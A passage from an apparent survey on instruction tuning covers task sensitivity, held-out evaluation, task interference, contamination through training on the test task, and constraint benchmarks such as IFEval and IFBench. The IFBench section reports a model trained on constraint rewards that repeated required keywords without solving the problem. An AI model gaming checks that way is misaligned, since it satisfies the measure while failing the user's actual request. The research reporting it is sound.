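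$$\mathrm{TSS} = \log \frac{p(y \mid i, u)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid i_k, u)}$$

The numerator is the probability of the answer under the real instruction, and the denominator is its average probability under the invented ones. A score near zero means the answer is about as likely whatever the instruction.

The restaurant review can illustrate the score with made-up probabilities. If a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 when told to choose the label that fits, and an average of 0.8 under four other instructions, the score is log(0.9/0.8), or about 0.12. If it gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 when told to choose the label that does not fit, and an average of 0.05 under the others, the score is log 12, or about 2.5. The second score is higher because the model has to use the instruction to get that answer.

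The score depends on which alternatives the generator produces. If one of the four alternatives in the "negative" example had been the opposite instruction, giving "negative" a probability of only 0.1, the average would drop to 0.625 and the score would triple to 0.36. Long answers also tend to get more extreme scores, because the log-probabilities add up over every token. Kadasi and colleagues therefore offer a second version, TSS++, which divides by the length of the answer, compares it only with the most confusable alternatives and adds a term for how probable the answer is.

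They used both versions to select training data from Alpaca, Dolly and part of Natural Instructions for three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. When they selected 5% of the data, the best method beat a random sample in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The average gain was 0.7 points on the sum of four benchmarks, or less than 0.2 points per benchmark.

That is weak evidence. The comparison is between the best of six methods, chosen after the fact, and one random sample. If all seven were equally good, the random sample would still lose in about eight of nine combinations. A version of the score won all eight, which is some evidence in its favor, but five of those wins went to versions that give high-scoring examples more weight, and the paper describes these as training on the whole dataset rather than on 5% of it. Across all budgets, a version of the score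 was best in four combinations and a random sample in three.

The largest gain was 6.1 points in Llama's total, when TSS++ was used to select 45% of Alpaca instead of taking a random sample of the same size. Scores rose on all four benchmarks. But these are multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. They don't measure whether the model follows instructions better, which selecting by TSS++ should help with if the idea behind the score is right.

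### A dataset with many instructions for each input

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already built a dataset, MUFFIN, on the pattern in the bottom row of the restaurant table. They suspected that training on thousands of inputs under one instruction teaches a model to attend to the input and neglect the instruction. MUFFIN instead pairs each of its 1,463 inputs with about 46 instructions.

ChatGPT generated most of the instructions by listing aspects of an input and then inventing tasks based on them. GPT-4 also matched some inputs with human-written definitions from Super-NaturalInstructions. ChatGPT then wrote the answers. In 72.5% of a sample of 200 examples, the instruction was correct and fit the input, and the answer was correct.

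An 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on MUFFIN averaged 44.6 over four benchmarks. Training on the best of eight other datasets, nearly all machine-generated, gave 36.6. Training on the same amount of data from Super-NaturalInstructions gave 48.6, though one of the four benchmarks is that collection's own test set. Human judges compared the two models' answers on a sample of 200 records from each benchmark and preferred the MUFFIN model's on three of the four.

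These figures are encouraging for the idea, but MUFFIN differs from the datasets it was compared with in more than the number of instructions per input. Lou and colleagues also turned many of its tasks into multiple-choice questions, which helped considerably with classification. Isolating the effect of varied instructions would require training another model on the same kinds of task and answer, with only one instruction per input.

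### Newer and larger models

An obvious objection to the early experiments is that they used weak models. T0 and the T5 models had at most 11 billion parameters, and their insensitivity to instructions in 2021 is weak evidence about current models. Some of the experiments' own results support this objection. T0++ distinguished between kinds of prompt that the smaller T0 did not, and the larger T5 made more use of label explanations. Kung and Peng also tested the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca by removing definitions only at test time. Its score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8 even though the prompt still contained a solved example, so it was clearly using the definitions.

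Size alone does not fully explain whether a model uses its instructions, since GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, learned as well from irrelevant prompts as from proper ones. And when a larger model does make more use of instructions, it may not have learned this from instruction data. An and colleagues tuned Gemma models on responses without the requests, and found that people accepted 84% of answers from the model with 2 billion parameters and 90% from the one with 9 billion, which had more pretraining.

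*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025) supports the same conclusion for larger models. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters on GPT4-Alpaca, Super-NaturalInstructions and Dolly. They damaged some or all of the instructions by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 78.6 on MMLU, 81.7 on BBH and 82.0 on GSM8K with every instruction damaged, compared with 78.1, 81.8 and 82.3 with clean instructions.

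Most of this damage was mild, and "Translate sentence French" is still a clear request. In a harsher test, they shuffled all the words in GPT4-Alpaca's instructions, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the result scored 62.3 on BBH, compared with 60.9 after training on the intact text. But the same model had scored 65.8 before any fine-tuning, so instruction tuning had produced no gain on BBH that damaged instructions could have removed. The prompts for these tests also contained solved examples, as in most of the 2023 experiments.

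The trained models were still sensitive to key words at test time. In one BBH task, the model must pick the sentence with the correct adjective order. In the printed examples from Alajrami and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Llama answered correctly when the question was misspelled but wrongly when "following" replaced "correct". So large models can learn from garbled instructions but still need a meaningful one when they do the task. This makes sense if they learned what the words mean before fine-tuning.

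Models can also use an instruction without following it exactly. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested whether instruction-tuned models answer with one of the labels given in the prompt. It found that they frequently do not, and that solved examples help only slightly. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy in nine of ten comparisons with base models, but made models less sensitive to the style of the labels in only five. These results suggest that fine-tuning does not reliably teach models to adopt a format specified in the instruction, although the early critics suspected that it teaches little beyond the output format.

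Some researchers argue that instruction tuning changes more than a model's surface behavior. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which tuning altered a model's attention to pick up relationships relevant to the instruction. It also reports that base and instruction-tuned models process repeated information differently. These changes are compatible with the response-tuning results. To show that the instructions in the data cause them, researchers would need to check whether they also appear in a model trained on the answers alone.

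## What a claim of generalisation to new tasks covers

Researchers tested most of these models on tasks they called "held-out" or "unseen", but the words have no fixed meaning. Depending on the paper, the test may involve a new dataset, a new kind of task, a new customer or a new language, and a good score supports a different claim in each case.

### What researchers hold out

In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested three of these cases. They pooled 1,991 tasks from eight collections, sorted them into more than 100 categories and fine-tuned Meta's OPT models on most of them. They tested the models on new records from the training datasets, on new datasets from categories that training had partly covered, and on categories absent from training. They treat the first case as ordinary multitask learning. They also use "task" and "dataset" interchangeably, so a "held-out task" can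 be a new question-answering dataset for a model already trained on several.

The table lists the other cases. Its entry on constraints refers to IFBench, a test of instruction following described at the end of this section.

| What is new at test time | Example | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Flan 2022 models on RTE | The model learned the task from its training data | Whether it can do any other task |
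| Dataset of a known task | UnifiedQA on twelve new question-answering datasets | The skill carries over to texts from other sources | Whether the model could do a task it knows only from a description |
| Task cluster | FLAN on NLI | Training on other kinds of task prepared the model for this one | How close the nearest remaining cluster is |
| Task format | T0 on sentence completion | The model can handle a form of question that no training dataset had | Whether training covered the same skill in another format |
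| Customer | InstructGPT on prompts from other API users | The model can serve people who supplied none of its data | Whether it can handle requests that such customers rarely make |
| Language | BLOOMZ on NLI in Thai | Training on tasks in other languages carries over | How much of the language the model saw in pretraining |
| Constraint | Tülu 3 on IFBench | The model can obey rules about an answer that it never practised | Whether it can obey rules that a program cannot check |

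These cases can't be ranked on a single scale because they change different things between training and testing. InstructGPT was tested on requests from new customers, but the kinds of request stayed the same, whereas BLOOMZ's test in Thai used both a new task and a new language.

FLAN's definition is among the strictest of those based on tasks. Wei and colleagues call a dataset unseen only if training included no dataset from any cluster it belongs to. They note that some earlier researchers required only that training exclude the dataset itself. Under that rule, RTE would count as an unseen task for a model trained on MNLI.

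### The same score on RTE from three models

Suppose that T0, T0++ and a Flan 2022 model all answer 81% of RTE correctly. The models' training lists determine what each score means.

T0's 39 training datasets include no NLI data, and T0++ adds datasets from SuperGLUE but not RTE and CB, the suite's NLI datasets. Both models' NLI scores are therefore zero-shot on a new task. T0++'s training data is closer to NLI, though, because it includes the sentence completion datasets COPA and HellaSwag, and the team had thought sentence completion might be too similar to NLI.

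The Flan 2022 score is an ordinary supervised result. The training collection includes RTE and all three rounds of ANLI, which *The Flan Collection* lists as "held-in". The test records are new, but the model was trained on others from the same dataset.

The intermediate case is a new dataset of a known task. None of the three scores is an example, though the score of T0++ would have been if the team had added CB to its training list. Flan-T5's results on WANLI and on MedNLI, an NLI dataset from clinical medicine, are examples because the model had trained on several other NLI datasets. *The Flan Collection* nevertheless calls both datasets "held-out", the same label it gives to MMLU and BBH.

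Held-in and held-out scores can also lead to opposite conclusions about how many tasks to train on. As the Flan team added training tasks, scores on the held-out MMLU kept rising for all but the smallest T5. Scores on RTE and the other held-in datasets peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell, although every training set included the held-in tasks. Anyone who looked only at held-in scores would have stopped adding tasks far too early.

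The T0 models' other scores change category as datasets are added to the training list. The table gives median accuracy in per cent from *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, with labels in brackets inferred from the paper's training lists.

| Test dataset | T0 | T0+ | T0++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 81.2 (new task) | 65.0 (new task) | 84.8 (new task) |
| Winogrande | 60.5 (new task) | 61.7 (new task) | 66.5 (new dataset) |
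| StoryCloze | 94.7 (new task) | 97.2 (new dataset) | 97.3 (new dataset) |
| COPA | 90.8 (new task) | 93.9 (new dataset) | 93.8 (new records) |
| WiC | 57.2 (new task) | 55.5 (new task) | 70.0 (new records) |
| HellaSwag | 33.7 (new task) | 85.8 (new records) | 85.7 (new records) |

Adding a dataset's own training records to the mixture raised the score on HellaSwag by 52 points and on WiC by 14.5. Scores on datasets that changed only from "new task" to "new dataset" rose by five points or less, though StoryCloze and COPA had little room to improve. Some of the HellaSwag gain must come from learning the prompt's format, since T0 had already reached 57.9% on HellaSwag when the prompts left out the instructions.

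A training list also covers only fine-tuning, so "new" in these papers means new to fine-tuning. Sanh and colleagues searched T5's pretraining text for long strings shared with the test sets and found matches for 156 of 3,000 RTE hypotheses, mostly short factual statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". Such statements have no premise or label attached, so they don't teach entailment, but they could help a model that labels a hypothesis "entailment" because the hypothesis is true. The team also suspected that pretraining includes some tasks outright, since many websites list trivia questions with their answers.

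### Where one task ends and another begins

All these labels depend on how researchers sort datasets into tasks, and Sanh and colleagues call the categories "fuzzy". Question answering gave them the most trouble. They thought sorting by content made more sense in principle, because most people would regard a history exam and a physics exam as different tasks and would care less whether either was multiple-choice, but they could not find clear boundaries between subjects. Datasets described as testing common sense covered grade-school science, do-it-yourself instructions and American cultural norms, and the team found most of the grade-school science questions in ARC difficult to answer.

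The T0 team therefore sorted datasets mainly by format, with separate groups for multiple-choice questions, questions whose answer is a phrase in a passage, and questions without a passage. Datasets in different groups can still test the same skill. ReCoRD counts as question answering because its answers are phrases in a passage, but all its questions ask which person or thing a gap refers to, which is coreference. The team left ReCoRD out of T0's training data only because it had set aside all of SuperGLUE.

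FLAN's team excluded paraphrase tasks from training because they seemed too close to NLI, and T0's team excluded sentence completion for the same reason. "Zero-shot on NLI" is therefore a slightly different claim for each model.

Sanh and colleagues kept paraphrase data partly because earlier work had found that a model trained on Quora Question Pairs before RTE did worse on RTE than a model trained on RTE alone. If the same holds when a model trains on many tasks at once, removing the paraphrase data made FLAN's test easier rather than stricter. The similarity of two tasks isn't enough to predict whether training on one helps with the other.

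### Tasks that help and tasks that interfere

Siboni and Rostami measured these effects directly in *A Helps B While B Hurts A* (2026). They had GPT-5-mini turn 110 papers on motor control into eight kinds of task, including definitions, multiple-choice questions, critiques of a study's methods and multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. Each training run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among the chosen kinds, and left out the kind under test. They did 751 runs on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

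They modelled the accuracy on a withheld task *T* as a sum of effects, one for each kind of task in the mixture:

$$y_T = \mu_T + \sum_{S} \beta_{S \to T}\, z_S$$

$z_S$ is 1 if the mixture includes task *S* and 0 if it doesn't, and $\beta_{S \to T}$ is the effect of *S* on *T*. The effect of *T* on *S* is a separate number and can have the opposite sign. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, replacing an average task with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 percentage points, but adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. The eight kinds form 28 pairs. The two effects clearly differed in 14 of these pairs and had clearly opposite signs in three.

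A single harmful task could cancel most of the benefit of the others. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on all seven other kinds of task raised its accuracy on multi-hop questions only from 20% to 22%. When the researchers dropped the three kinds with negative estimated effects, mainly the critiques, accuracy reached 34% with the same number of training examples. Choosing the kinds most similar to the target worked less well, because similarity doesn't indicate whether a task helps or harms. In four of eight cases, that method selected the most harmful task available.

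The study also bears on FLAN's finding that adding clusters improves scores on held-out tasks. Suppose that every extra task brings a general benefit *γ* on top of its own effect, so that a mixture of *d* tasks gains *γd*. Since *d* is the sum of the $z_S$, adding any constant *c* to every *β* and subtracting it from *γ* changes nothing:

$$\sum_S (\beta_{S \to T} + c)\, z_S + (\gamma - c)\, d = \sum_S \beta_{S \to T}\, z_S + \gamma d$$

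Therefore, no amount of data can distinguish the claim that more tasks help from the claim that the average added task helps. The second claim allows for tasks that add nothing or do harm, and FLAN's sentiment cluster added almost nothing. A rising average over held-out tasks also does not guarantee an improvement on each of them.

Siboni and Rostami's tasks were synthetic and came from one narrow body of text, so we can't tell from their results which FLAN clusters help with NLI. A program scored the open answers by their similarity to references written by GPT-5-mini. Because the total number of examples was fixed, mixtures with fewer kinds of task also had more examples of each, which may explain part of the gains. The pattern of effects was different when the researchers repeated the study on abstracts about cancer treatment, although that test was much smaller. The study is still enough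 to refute the assumption that effects between tasks are always positive or symmetric, which is all the argument about held-out clusters requires.

### Training on the test task

A task can also stop being new to a model before fine-tuning begins, because some developers now put instruction data into the later stages of pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call the wider practice "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of a test's tasks during training without using the test's own questions. It includes adding instruction data to pretraining, rewriting web text as questions and answers, and choosing pretraining data by how well small trial models score on benchmarks. They consider the practice legitimate and doubt that anyone could detect or prevent it.

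They measured its effect on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, which they divided into those trained before and after November 2023. From about that date, developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. They then fitted this formula to the models' scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

*A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the amount of computation used in pretraining, *r* is the score from guessing, and $c_e$ is the point at which scores rise above guessing. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so *θ* is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. *θ* was more than 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

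The researchers next fine-tuned every model on the same data for each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, in some cases from chance to well above it. Afterwards, the newer models' remaining advantage was small and not statistically significant on either test.

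Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, they fine-tuned only the larger of the older models, which gained an advantage over the other older models similar to the one the newer models had. Fine-tuning both groups removed it. In the second, they changed the format of the questions. Newer models had no significant advantage on ARC and HellaSwag under the usual method, which scores each option as a continuation of the question. A large gap appeared when the prompt listed all the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does. Scoring the MMLU options as continuations instead made the gap on that benchmark disappear. The newer models were evidently better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more.

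This complicates the use of MMLU as a held-out test for Flan 2022. The collection contains ARC and other multiple-choice datasets, the same kind of data Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used as preparation, so a Flan-T5 model had trained on MMLU's task without seeing any of its questions. Its MMLU score is good evidence that it can answer new questions on new subjects, but weak evidence that it can follow instructions for an unfamiliar kind of task.

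Giving all models the same training on a task before testing them makes comparisons fairer, but it can't support a claim about new tasks, because the task is no longer new to any of the models. The method also needs suitable training data, which may not exist for an unusual task. The results cover models and tests from 2022 to 2024, so they provide little evidence about how much of the progress since then has the same cause.

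### Constraints that a program can check

The tests discussed so far measure whether a model gets a task right, which it can sometimes do without using the instruction. Other tests measure whether the model follows the instruction. The best known is IFEval, from 2023. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, according to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025). A constraint might set a number of words or require a certain keyword, and a short program checks whether the answer complies.

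By 2025, even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 constraints. Some developers had said so, including Nvidia, whose technical report for Nemotron-4 describes training data made with IFEval's list. Pyatkin's team therefore wrote 58 new constraints and built a second test, IFBench, with 300 prompts. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires every *N*th word to be in French. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

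The team then tried to train the skill through reinforcement learning. They took prompts from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data and attached constraints from IFEval's 25 types and 29 further types they had written for training. The models received a reward whenever the program confirmed that an answer met a constraint. The table gives scores in per cent, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates on open-ended requests.

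| Model | IFEval (known constraints) | IFBench (new constraints) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B, before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| after training on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| after training on constraints and general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B base model, after training on constraints | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 |

Training removed 59% of Tülu 3's failures on known constraints and 26% of its failures on new ones, so less than half of the benefit carried over. The point gains, 11 on known constraints and 19 on new ones, overstate how well it generalised, because it had far more room to improve on IFBench, which tests the new constraints.

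The new constraints were also partly familiar. Pyatkin and colleagues divided one list of constraint types between training and testing, and they designed the training types to teach copying, counting and formatting, which IFBench also tests. IFBench is therefore closer to a new dataset of a known task than to a new task cluster. IFEval's own constraints contributed little to the IFBench result. When the team kept the 29 training types and varied the number of IFEval types from 5 to 25, the IFBench score changed much less than the IFEval score.

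In one experiment, even when a constraint was familiar, models trained on one range of numbers and tested on a separate one consistently did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's range. For example, the limit on the number of sentences was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked as well as training on the exact range, and often better.

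Following an instruction also involves more than obeying its constraints. After the training, a GPT-4.1 judge rated Tülu 3's answers to the underlying requests lower than before. One model, asked to solve a problem about flower prices using certain keywords and at least 972 words, repeated the keywords over and over and never addressed the problem. Adding a reward for general quality restored the AlpacaEval 2 score almost completely but removed most of the gain on IFBench. The Qwen model had the best IFBench score in the table but almost never won a comparison on open-ended requests, partly because it had received no other fine-tuning.

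IFBench's prompts combine the two kinds of instruction data by adding a constraint, made from a template with slots for numbers and words, to a real user's request from WildChat. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their constraints seem contrived and that many of the constraints users set are harder to check. IFBench also applies each constraint to the whole answer. *LIFT* (2026) introduces a test that adds constraints with a narrower scope, as well as requirements about content.

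## Which definitions admit recast datasets

A prompt in IFBench combines a real user's request with a constraint that a program filled in from a template. Most researchers would call the whole prompt an instruction, but they use different criteria: its form, who wrote it, whether users ask for such things, or what a model learns from it. The choice of criterion matters little for IFBench, but it determines whether P3 or FLAN counts as instruction data.

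### Four definitions

A definition based on form counts any pair of an instruction and a response as instruction data. Chen and Arora's Princeton lecture *Instruction Tuning* (2024) defines the method as supervised fine-tuning on pairs of prompt and completion, and its first example is FLAN. This definition is attractive because anyone can apply it by reading the data, without finding out who wrote a prompt or guessing what users want. The training loss depends on neither. But the definition does not specify what counts as an instruction. If any text that identifies the task counts, T5's tag "sst2 sentence:" is an instruction, and adding a prefix turns any labelled dataset into instruction data.

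The definition by origin treats an instruction as something a person wrote as a request. People who want a result mention details that a template's writer could not have foreseen, as the editor did with the column on city birds. A dataset's origin also doesn't change when users' habits do, and it matters for reasons other than performance, such as whether the writers were paid or agreed to publication. But origin predicts quality poorly. People wrote both Dolly and OpenAssistant, yet models trained on them had very different win rates on open-ended requests.

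A definition by distribution requires the data to resemble what users ask, regardless of who wrote the data. *Mult-Task Learning and Instruction Tuning*, a Carnegie Mellon lecture by Ippolito and Xiong (2024), gives the aim as a diverse set of instructions that match the tasks real users might bring to a model. This definition is the most practical of the four because developers build models for users. A template can qualify if people often make that request, while a riddle that a volunteer made up might not. However, applying the definition requires choosing which users the data should represent. When Ji and colleagues generated Chinese training data, they translated Alpaca's seed examples and rewrote some that relied heavily on Western culture. The original seeds presumably suited American users better than Chinese ones.

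The definition by effect counts any data that make a model follow instructions as instruction data. Developers want this outcome and can test for it. If a model trained on templates does what users ask, it hardly matters whether the templates sound natural. But the definition is too broad. Training a base model on answers alone, as in response tuning, can teach it to respond to questions, so a set of answers with no instructions would count as instruction data. The same dataset could also count for one model but not another. FLAN's mixture, for example, improved large models on held-out tasks but made small ones worse.

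It is also not always clear which data produced the effect. Ji and colleagues found that their model translated well after only 200,000 generated examples, and suggested that the ability might come from their base model, Bloomz. Bloomz had already been trained on translation tasks in xP3mt.

### Seven datasets under four definitions

The table applies each definition to seven datasets. The verdicts are interpretations and do not come from the datasets' creators. The verdicts about effect rest on experiments that used different base models and tests.

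| Dataset | Form | Origin | Distribution | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | yes | templates only | no | yes, on new tasks with fixed answers |
| FLAN | yes | templates only | no | yes, on new tasks, in large models |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | yes | disputable | no | yes, on new task definitions |
| xP3 | yes | templates only | no | yes, on new tasks, but answers are often too short |
| InstructGPT's supervised data | mostly | mostly | yes, for OpenAI's early users | yes, on users' requests |
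| Alpaca | yes | no | disputable | partly, on open-ended requests |
| Aya Dataset | yes | mostly | disputable | tested within mixtures |

Form is the only criterion that all four recast collections fully meet. Every P3 template, for example, had to state a task. InstructGPT's data, which many people would regard as the clearest case of instruction data, meet this criterion less fully because some customers' prompts never stated a task.

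The "templates only" entries depend on what one counts. People wrote the templates, so each template can count as one instruction. O'Connor's lecture *Instructions and Alignment* (2025) reproduces a table from *Super-NaturalInstructions* that uses this method and lists 620 instructions for FLAN, 2,052 for P3 and 14,378 for InstructGPT. The InstructGPT figure is the number of individual prompts, including some for validation. By this measure, P3 has about twice as many human-written instructions as LIMA, the dataset of 1,030 pairs used in the response-tuning experiments.

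Counting every filled-in prompt instead gives far larger totals. In a chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* reproduced in O'Connor's slides, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) credit Aya with 503 million instructions in 114 languages. Singh and colleagues count 513 million examples in the collection, of which people individually wrote or edited only about 204,000.

Reported sizes for the same dataset can differ. Singh and colleagues list 12 million examples for P3, while OpenAI's researchers counted 96 million in the T0++ mixture, which comes from P3. The larger figure may count each record once per template, with about eight templates per dataset, but neither paper gives this explanation.

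Super-NaturalInstructions is the hardest dataset to classify by the origin of its instructions, because only some of its task definitions were originally written as directions to annotators. Even those are each paired with thousands of inputs, so a real request becomes a template. A strict definition based on origin would count the original directions as instruction data but not the dataset made from them.

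Alpaca's requests may not match the distribution of requests people actually make. They were generated with a GPT model, and although many are plausible, such as requests for recipes, emails and lists of ideas, they are not a sample of real use, and the method does not compare them with one. One could do so by sorting Alpaca's requests and a log of real requests into the same categories and comparing the shares.

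The Aya Dataset raises the same doubt even though people wrote it. The organisers encouraged contributors to submit examples that represented their language, literature, history and region. This produced material that no English dataset could supply, but examples chosen to represent a culture may differ from what its members ordinarily type into a chatbot. The dataset is marked "mostly" under origin because roughly one pair in ten began as a recast or translated record, and it is hard to say when an edited template becomes a person's own request.

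### Usage in courses, textbooks and surveys

Most teaching material defines instruction data by form and then sorts it by origin. *Post-Training (I) Instruction Tuning* (Huang, 2025), a lecture for a course on large language models, divides the subject into public NLP datasets, crowdsourced datasets, datasets generated by language models, and mixtures. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish four ways to make instruction-tuning data: people write the examples, a program fills templates from labelled datasets, researchers reuse annotation guidelines, or language models help at each stage. They describe templates as more common than writing examples by hand, which is slow and expensive.

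O'Connor uses a broader definition that includes a prompt and response with a rating, so data for training a reward model also count as instruction data. On the same slide, O'Connor notes that many datasets borrow from similar sources and calls the situation "very confusing".

Singh and colleagues also group datasets under one broad term and record how each was made. Their table of instruction-tuning datasets lists the generation method as templates for P3, Flan 2022 and xP3, synthetic generation for Alpaca, and human annotation for the Aya Dataset. This column is useful but coarse. It describes xP3 as templates applied to English datasets, although the same table gives English as 39% of xP3.

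Other sources define instruction tuning in a way that would exclude recast data, then use recast data as their example. Hanada's (2026) lecture notes, *Deep Learning for Physicists*, describe instruction fine-tuning as training on pairs "tailored to align with the target users' needs". The notes then give FLAN, with its 62 datasets, as an example and present it as the original work. FLAN's team chose those datasets because they were public and covered many NLP tasks, without surveying any users.

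In a slide titled "Multi-Task Training has Morphed into Instruction Tuning", Ippolito and Xiong give two reasons for the change: developers shouldn't tune only on NLP tasks, and the instructions should match what users want. The slide cites the T0 paper, although T0 was tuned only on NLP tasks. The title is right about the history, since the newer aim grew out of the older method, but the citation makes it look as if T0 was already built with that aim.

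Shi's doctoral thesis, *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), defines the method as training models on instructions with human-written completions to help them follow users' instructions. This definition requires a person to write the answer, but not the request. An RTE annotator's label might therefore count, while Alpaca would not qualify because a model wrote its answers. Shi nevertheless discusses instruction datasets that language models created.

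Ji and colleagues hold that models truly understood instructions only with methods such as RLHF. This amounts to defining instruction tuning by its effect on the model, and FLAN and T0 don't meet that definition. Yet they too list both under instruction tuning. In all these cases, the definitions differ much more than the lists of examples. An author who defines instruction data by what users need should either drop FLAN from the list or explain why it belongs there.

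### A survey of RLHF models that included BLOOMZ

Loose usage affects the classifications built on it. In *Opening up ChatGPT*, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) graded the openness of alternatives to ChatGPT. To be included, a project had to aim for openness and be a large language model with RLHF. They assessed 15 projects on 13 features, including the availability of "RLHF data" and "RLHF weights". The two ranked most open were OpenAssistant and BigScience's entry for BLOOMZ and mT0, models that were trained on xP3 without any RLHF.

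BLOOMZ and mT0 did not meet the survey's own criterion for inclusion. Liesenfeld and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with synthetic data, writing that datasets such as Self-Instruct stretched the definition of RLHF because the feedback no longer came directly from people. But Self-Instruct contains no feedback, only requests and answers for supervised fine-tuning. They did not raise the same objection to xP3, although it applies there too.

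Liesenfeld and colleagues appear to have used "RLHF" for whatever training makes a model follow instructions. In their paper's abstract, they complain that few projects share "the all-important instruction-tuning". In the abstract they posted with their code, they make nearly the same complaint about "the all-important RLHF components".

The team kept updating the table online, and the last version explicitly uses the broader meaning. According to a note, "RL" may refer to RLHF or to other fine-tuning that fosters instruction-following behaviour. The table lists xP3 as the "RL base" for BLOOMZ and gives it the top rating for open data. The same row lists BLOOMZ and mT0 as the "LLM base", but those models came from training the actual base models, BLOOM and mT5, on xP3.

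BLOOMZ has 12.0 points in that version, second only to a model from the Allen Institute with 12.5. The table gives one point for an open feature and half a point for a partly open one. Without its one point for RL data and half point for RL weights, BLOOMZ would have 10.5 and still be second, ahead of a model with 10.0. So the loose category hardly affected the ranking, but applying the entry criterion strictly would have removed BLOOMZ altogether, along with models such as Alpaca and Dolly whose developers had used only supervised fine-tuning.

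Whether this was a serious mistake depends on what a reader wants from the table. xP3 is public whatever it is called, so the table gives correct information to a reader looking for an open model. A researcher looking for human preferences between answers would instead find labels and templates in xP3. Liesenfeld and colleagues cared about this stage partly because it relies on human annotators' labour. Annotators did much of that labour for xP3 years earlier, when they labelled the original datasets.

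In February 2025, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) announced a successor, the European Open Source AI Index, and described the earlier project as an index of "instruction-tuned" models without mentioning RLHF. The new categories are "Base Model Data" and "End User Model Data", which means the data for the model that people interact with. In the new index's *BLOOMZ* entry, xP3 is now listed under "End User Model Data", and a note describes the training as "multitask finetuning (instruction tuning)". Models trained on recast data are still prominent in the index, where BLOOMZ and mT0 were listed third and sixth in August 2026.

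The new names solve the original problem because they refer to a stage of production rather than a method. In *Assessing data transparency*, a guide to the index, Blankvoort (2026) says the two kinds of data are assessed separately because fine-tuning gives a model a specific role, such as a helpful assistant, and because developers often publish only the fine-tuning data. But readers can no longer tell from the categories whether the data contain labels, written answers or preferences. Recast data also fall into both categories, since xP3 is end-user data for BLOOMZ, while the Flan examples in Olmo 3's mid-training would be base-model data.

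The entries also link to the wrong weights, which better names could not prevent. The BLOOMZ entry lists xP3 but links to BLOOMZ-P3, which BigScience fine-tuned on the English-only P3. The European Open Source AI Index's *mT0* entry pairs xP3 with mT0-XXL-P3 in the same way, and its link for the base model's weights goes to "mt0-xxl-mt", which is another fine-tuned version. A reader who wanted to measure what xP3 adds to a base model could download both the wrong fine-tuned model and the wrong base model.

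### One term or two

The main argument for keeping a single broad term is that the training is the same whatever the source of the data. Zeng and Huang (2026), in *StatLLaMA*, a study of language models for statistics, write that instruction tuning has the same objective as other supervised fine-tuning and differs only in its data. They list recast NLP tasks, manual annotation, synthetic data and real users' conversations as sources. Developers now mix these sources freely, as in Aya and Tülu 3, and renaming the training whenever the proportions changed would be awkward.

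Many datasets would also not fit a division into recast and human-written data. Alpaca is neither, an Aya pair that began as a template is partly both, and ShareGPT combines human-written requests with a model's answers. Researchers would soon need four or five terms instead of two, and would argue about borderline cases.

The argument for separate terms is that knowing a dataset's origin helps a reader predict what it contains, starting with the length of its answers. In *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in models that answer questions about images. They accept recast datasets as instruction data, under the name "data adaptation", but warn that the short answers in these datasets may limit how much a model writes. They also report two remedies. The ChatBridge team added words such as "short" and "brief" to the instructions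 to ask explicitly for short answers. The M³IT team had ChatGPT expand the original answers using the question and information about the image.

Both remedies weaken the argument, because a record's origin predicts the length of its answer only if developers keep the original answers unchanged. M³IT's records still come from labelled datasets, but their answers are no longer short.

Coverage is harder to fix, because a recast collection can include a task only if somebody has already built a dataset for it. Yin, Fu and colleagues observe that such datasets often fail to meet people's needs, for instance in conversations with several turns. Rewording a sentiment template cannot turn it into a conversation in which the user changes their mind. FLAN also had no cluster for brainstorming, which made up more than a tenth of the prompts from OpenAI's customers.

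With separate terms, readers would also know which claims to expect. Researchers who recast datasets know which task each record belongs to, so they can hold out a whole cluster of tasks and make claims about how the model performs on new ones. OpenAI could hold out customers, but it had no comparable list of tasks to exclude from its customers' requests. It could, however, make claims about how well the model served people like those customers, which a score on held-out NLI doesn't measure.

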